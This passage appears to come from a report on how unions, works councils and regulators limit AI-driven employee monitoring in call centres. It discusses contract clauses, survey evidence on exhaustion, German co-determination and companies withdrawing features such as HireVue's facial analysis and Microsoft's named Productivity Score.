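Unions have started to worry about definitions for this reason. In a webinar summarised by CWA (2025), Jerome Morrison, an officer of a local branch of the union, called AI "too much of a catch-all term" for contracts and wanted unions to specify whether they mean machine learning, automated management software or surveillance. A union official interviewed by O'Brady and Doellgast similarly complained about the words "could" and "may", which management tended to interpret in its own favour.

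Employers can also try to remove a clause when a contract expires. CWA's *AT&T "Legacy T" Bargaining Report #28*, an undated bulletin, describes the company's proposals to remove or change several letters in the contract. The angriest exchange was over call monitoring. According to the union, members had lived in constant fear of secret monitoring until they won the clause on it after many years of bargaining.

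Workers had to strike to win some protections. CWA's *The Union Difference in Telecom Builds on Past Fights Over Workplace Technology* describes an 18-day strike at Bell Atlantic, now Verizon, more than 25 years ago. Workers eventually got protections against electronic surveillance and some time off the phones. The time off the phones may have reduced stress as much as the surveillance protections did.

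Newer contracts mix bans, limits and promises to talk. Staff who work on Google Help for the contractor Accenture won a ban on keystroke monitoring, according to Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024). St. Pierre's *3,000 United Steelworkers members reach new contract with TELUS* (2026) reports that about 3,000 workers at the Canadian telecoms company, including call-centre staff, ratified a contract with new limits on GPS tracking. GPS limits mostly help technicians on the road. The contract runs until the end of 2031, so if the company brings in a new scoring tool next year, workers could wait years to renegotiate.

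CWA's *It's in Your Contract* describes contracts at Microsoft that require the company to notify the union when AI affects its members' work, and one at Frontier Communications in California that sets up a structure for dealing with AI tools. These clauses are weaker than a ban, because the employer can hear the union's objections and still go ahead. But management can face consequences if it skips the required steps. Journalists at Politico won an arbitration case after the company introduced AI tools without following the safeguards in their contract. That case concerned journalism rather than monitoring, but the same argument could work against a call-centre tool.

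The union prefers that employers bargain before they adopt a tool. This makes sense, because once a company has signed a three-year licence and trained its supervisors, a union that objects is asking it to write off that money.

### Union action and emotional exhaustion

O'Brady and Doellgast also tested whether union action is linked to workers' well-being. They used the 2017 survey behind the call-centre stress figures given earlier, narrowed to 1,894 workers at six large telecoms employers. They held seven interviews with union leaders beforehand and discussed the results with six focus groups of union representatives afterwards.

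Workers rated how helpful their union was with fair monitoring, training, protection from unfair discipline, and predictable schedules. They also rated whether monitoring data helped them develop their skills and whether the metrics were reasonable. The survey measured the outcome, emotional exhaustion, by asking how often, from never to daily, workers had feelings such as being burned out from work.

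Workers who found their union more helpful were less exhausted. The standardised link was −0.21, so workers who rated the union one standard deviation higher (roughly, the typical spread of the answers) were on average about a fifth of a standard deviation less exhausted. Workers' views of monitoring accounted for a little under half of this link. Those who found the union helpful were more likely to say that monitoring developed their skills and that the metrics were reasonable, and workers who said so were less exhausted. Reasonable metrics had the strongest direct link with exhaustion, at −0.29.

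Few of these workers thought their union had fixed the problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement that monitoring helped them develop 1.96 on average, and the statement that metrics were reasonable 2.51.

The interviews suggest how a union might make a difference. At one call centre, union representatives told a director that supervisors spent all day in their cubicles searching calls for mistakes when they should have been on the floor helping people. Another local branch gave mock awards to bad managers and publicised them in its newsletter. These accounts make the proposed explanation more believable, though they come from people who have reason to think that unions help.

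The survey can't establish that union action reduced exhaustion. Respondents answered only once, and exhausted workers may judge everything more harshly, including the union and the metrics. The response rate was also very low. All the respondents had a union, so the study compares more and less helpful unions, but doesn't compare either with having no union. A stronger study would measure exhaustion before and after a monitoring clause takes effect at some call centres, and over the same period at similar call centres without the clause.

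### What union members know about their contracts

Hertel-Fernandez asked 1,634 American union members in early 2025 whether their contracts had any of six kinds of clause on electronic monitoring and automated management. Thirty-eight percent reported at least one. Notice was the most common, at 23%, followed by an explanation of how the employer uses the data, at 18%. Access to the data is the rarest right according to the published summary, but in the detailed results the right to correct data is the rarest, at 12%. Either way, clauses that would help Tomas challenge a particular score are less common than those that would tell him about the software.

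Another 42% didn't know whether their contract had such a clause, and about 20% said it had none. Among those who gave a definite answer, about two-thirds reported a clause. If all the unsure members were also covered, the total would be 80%, so these figures don't establish that most union members lack these protections.

Contracts are long, and many members have never needed to look up the section on monitoring, so they may not know what it says. Unions also vary in how much they involve members. Among members who remembered the last negotiations, 41% said their union had invited members to bargaining sessions. A worker who knows the contract well could still be unsure whether an old clause on "observations" covers automated tools.

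Some contract clauses depend more than others on workers knowing about them. A union officer can respond to a notice even if most members never hear of it. But a right to correct wrong data is nearly useless to an agent who doesn't know she has it, because nobody else will check her scores.

DAIR's *Contract Language*, a web page from an AI research institute, describes a University of California, Berkeley inventory of technology clauses from more than 175 agreements, out of over 500 reviewed. That is about a third, close to the 38% in the survey. The inventory covers all kinds of workplace technology and isn't a random sample, so the match may be partly luck.

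Contract clauses on monitoring don't seem to be concentrated where monitoring is heaviest. Retail and manufacturing workers report above-average monitoring, but their contracts were among the least likely to cover it. Contracts in finance, information and transport were more likely to do so. Some of these groups are very small (only 23 respondents worked in finance), and small samples also limit comparisons between unions. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Additional survey results in tables*, 34.8% of CWA members report a clause, but this figure is based on 56 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly a half.

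Surprisingly, 51% of members whose contract dated from 2021 or earlier reported a clause, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Perhaps people who remember when an old contract was negotiated are unusually active in their union and know more about what the contract contains. Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a clause, which fits the history at Bell Atlantic.

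Members with a clause were more likely to feel they had a say in how their employer used technology. On a five-point scale, the difference was about one point, or 0.75 after adjusting for the kind of worker, sector and union. This could mean that the clauses work, or that people who pay attention to their union notice both its clauses and its influence.

### Consent before use in Germany

German employees can elect a works council, which represents everyone at the workplace and is legally separate from the union. The employer needs the council's agreement on certain subjects, including technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. According to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, the two sides must agree before such an AI system goes live. If staff elect a council after the system is already running, the council can still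 claim this right. The employer must also pay for an outside expert when the council needs one to assess the technology.

An American employer must generally bargain with a union over new monitoring that could lead to discipline, but once talks reach a genuine deadlock it can usually impose its last offer, unless the contract forbids that. The union therefore has to win its protection in advance, perhaps with a strike. A German works council has a veto from the start. If talks deadlock, the dispute goes to a conciliation committee with a neutral chair, and an employer that introduces the monitoring anyway risks a court injunction.

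The threshold for this right is low. Hörl reports in *Germany* (2025) that a headset system needs works-council consent if it lets supervisors listen to conversations between employees, even if it never records them. Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2024) describes the case, which went to the Federal Labour Court. Workers took headsets from a shared pool each day, most could choose whether to use one, and the system could not record speech. The local works council still lost, because the court held that the right belonged to the company-wide council. Given the low threshold, a German restaurant with a works council would almost certainly need consent for a talking headset like Burger King's Patty, which measures politeness as well as carrying speech.

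According to a research note for the German parliament, the Bundestag, few published judgments specifically concern call-centre monitoring. Those judgments deal more with how the employer must involve the works council than with how much monitoring is acceptable. Employers and works councils negotiate the acceptable level themselves, so it is set in private agreements that outsiders rarely see.

In October 2022, management and the group works council at Deutsche Telekom, which has more than 90,000 employees in Germany, signed an "AI Manifesto". As Haipeter (2024) describes it, the company may not use AI to analyse, influence or control employees' emotions or mental state. Only people may draw conclusions that seriously affect an employee, and employees can ask for a review when a system affects them indirectly.

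The ban on analysing emotions came more than two years before the EU's and appears to be broader. In Haipeter's account, it has no exception for written text, so it seems to cover Tomas's chat messages and call transcripts as well as his voice. It also prohibits influencing emotions, so it could apply to a chatbot that tries to cheer him up before offering him a late shift.

The works council sorts new AI systems into five levels of risk. Harmless ones need no further negotiation. The highest level covers systems that could monitor someone's behaviour or performance with consequences for pay, and the council rejects these unless an evaluation rules out such uses. Members told the researchers that they rarely had to use their veto, and that when they did, it was often because of a misunderstanding. A rarely used veto can still be powerful, since managers may drop proposals they expect the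 council to refuse, but its rare use could equally mean that the council approves nearly everything. The study describes categories and procedures but doesn't identify a product that the council stopped, so it doesn't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

A clearer case of workers blocking a system comes from Norway. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2022) compares call centres at two similar telecoms companies, one German and one Norwegian. Greco (2023) recounts in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* that the Norwegian company introduced AI-enabled software that increased surveillance, as well as video monitoring that recorded workers' screens. When talks failed, the union went to the data-protection authority, which ruled that the monitoring system broke the law. Management then returned to negotiations.

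At the German company, the works council had agreements that required management to consult it before buying new technology and to set out its digital plans for the next two years. Preventing a bad system this way is more efficient than getting a regulator to condemn it later. But Virginia Doellgast, one of the researchers, points out in Greco's article that Norway's data-protection law covers every worker, while many Germans have a weak works council or no collective agreement.

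In December 2024 a regional court in Hesse considered a works agreement on a new personnel system. The agreement set conditions for monitoring employees through log data but had no comprehensive rules on data protection. According to Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law*, a works council has no enforceable right to bargain over data protection as such. It can refuse a monitoring function, but it may have to leave questions like storage and security to the GDPR.

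Company size also affects what a works council can do. Nearly 80% of Deutsche Telekom's workforce belonged to a union, and its works council had a committee of IT specialists. Haipeter cites research showing that councils at smaller firms often lack the time and technical knowledge to do more than react. The council at an outsourced call centre with 60 agents may have the same legal rights as Telekom's but nobody who can understand the vendor's documentation.

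### Features that companies withdrew

Companies sometimes drop a monitoring feature even when no contract or ruling requires it. HireVue, which sells software for assessing recorded job interviews, used to analyse candidates' faces as well as their answers. The privacy group EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019, and in January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped the facial analysis. The company said its language analysis had improved so much that analysing faces added little.

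HireVue continued to score interviews automatically after it stopped analyzing facial expressions. The change helped candidates whose expressions were unusual, perhaps because of a disability, but it may have hurt those whose accents lead to transcription errors, since more of the score now depended on words.

Microsoft made a similar change to its Productivity Score within weeks. In late 2020 the product let managers see, by name, how often each employee had used email, chat and other Microsoft tools over the previous 28 days. Wolfie Christl, who later wrote the study of Genesys, was among those who objected publicly. On 1 December 2020 Microsoft announced that it would remove the names and show the figures only for the organisation as a whole. It later renamed the product Adoption Score.

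Microsoft did not restore names to the score, but its separate usage reports for administrators can still list activity by person. Since 2021 these reports have hidden names by default, though an administrator can switch them back on. Anthropic's Smart Reports work in much the same way, so this arrangement may be becoming the industry's usual compromise. It protects workers from managers who are merely curious, but not from a manager who has already decided to build a case against somebody.

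Barclays backed down in a similar way in February 2020. The bank had been testing software at its London headquarters that tracked how long staff spent working at their computers and sent messages to those who did too little. After complaints from staff and critical press coverage, Barclays said managers would no longer see data on individuals.

In June 2022 Microsoft also announced that it would remove emotion inference from its facial-analysis service, partly because scientists don't agree on what emotions are or how faces express them. It kept selling software that rates the sentiment of written text, so a customer could still score employees' moods from their messages.

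In each of these cases the company gave up the most conspicuous part, such as a face or a name, and kept a less conspicuous way to do some of the same things. The withdrawals still had some value, because a manager who sees only a department's average can't easily use it to discipline one person. But the public can object only to features it notices, and journalists pay far more attention to office workers' software than to the programs that score insurance or telecoms agents. Productivity Score probably drew more attention because many of the people who wrote about it used Microsoft Office themselves.

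A company can also reverse a voluntary change whenever it likes. Unions and works councils could make such a change last by copying the company's announcement into their next agreement and defining the score broadly enough to cover versions calculated from different data. The employer would then have to negotiate before showing workers' names alongside their scores again.
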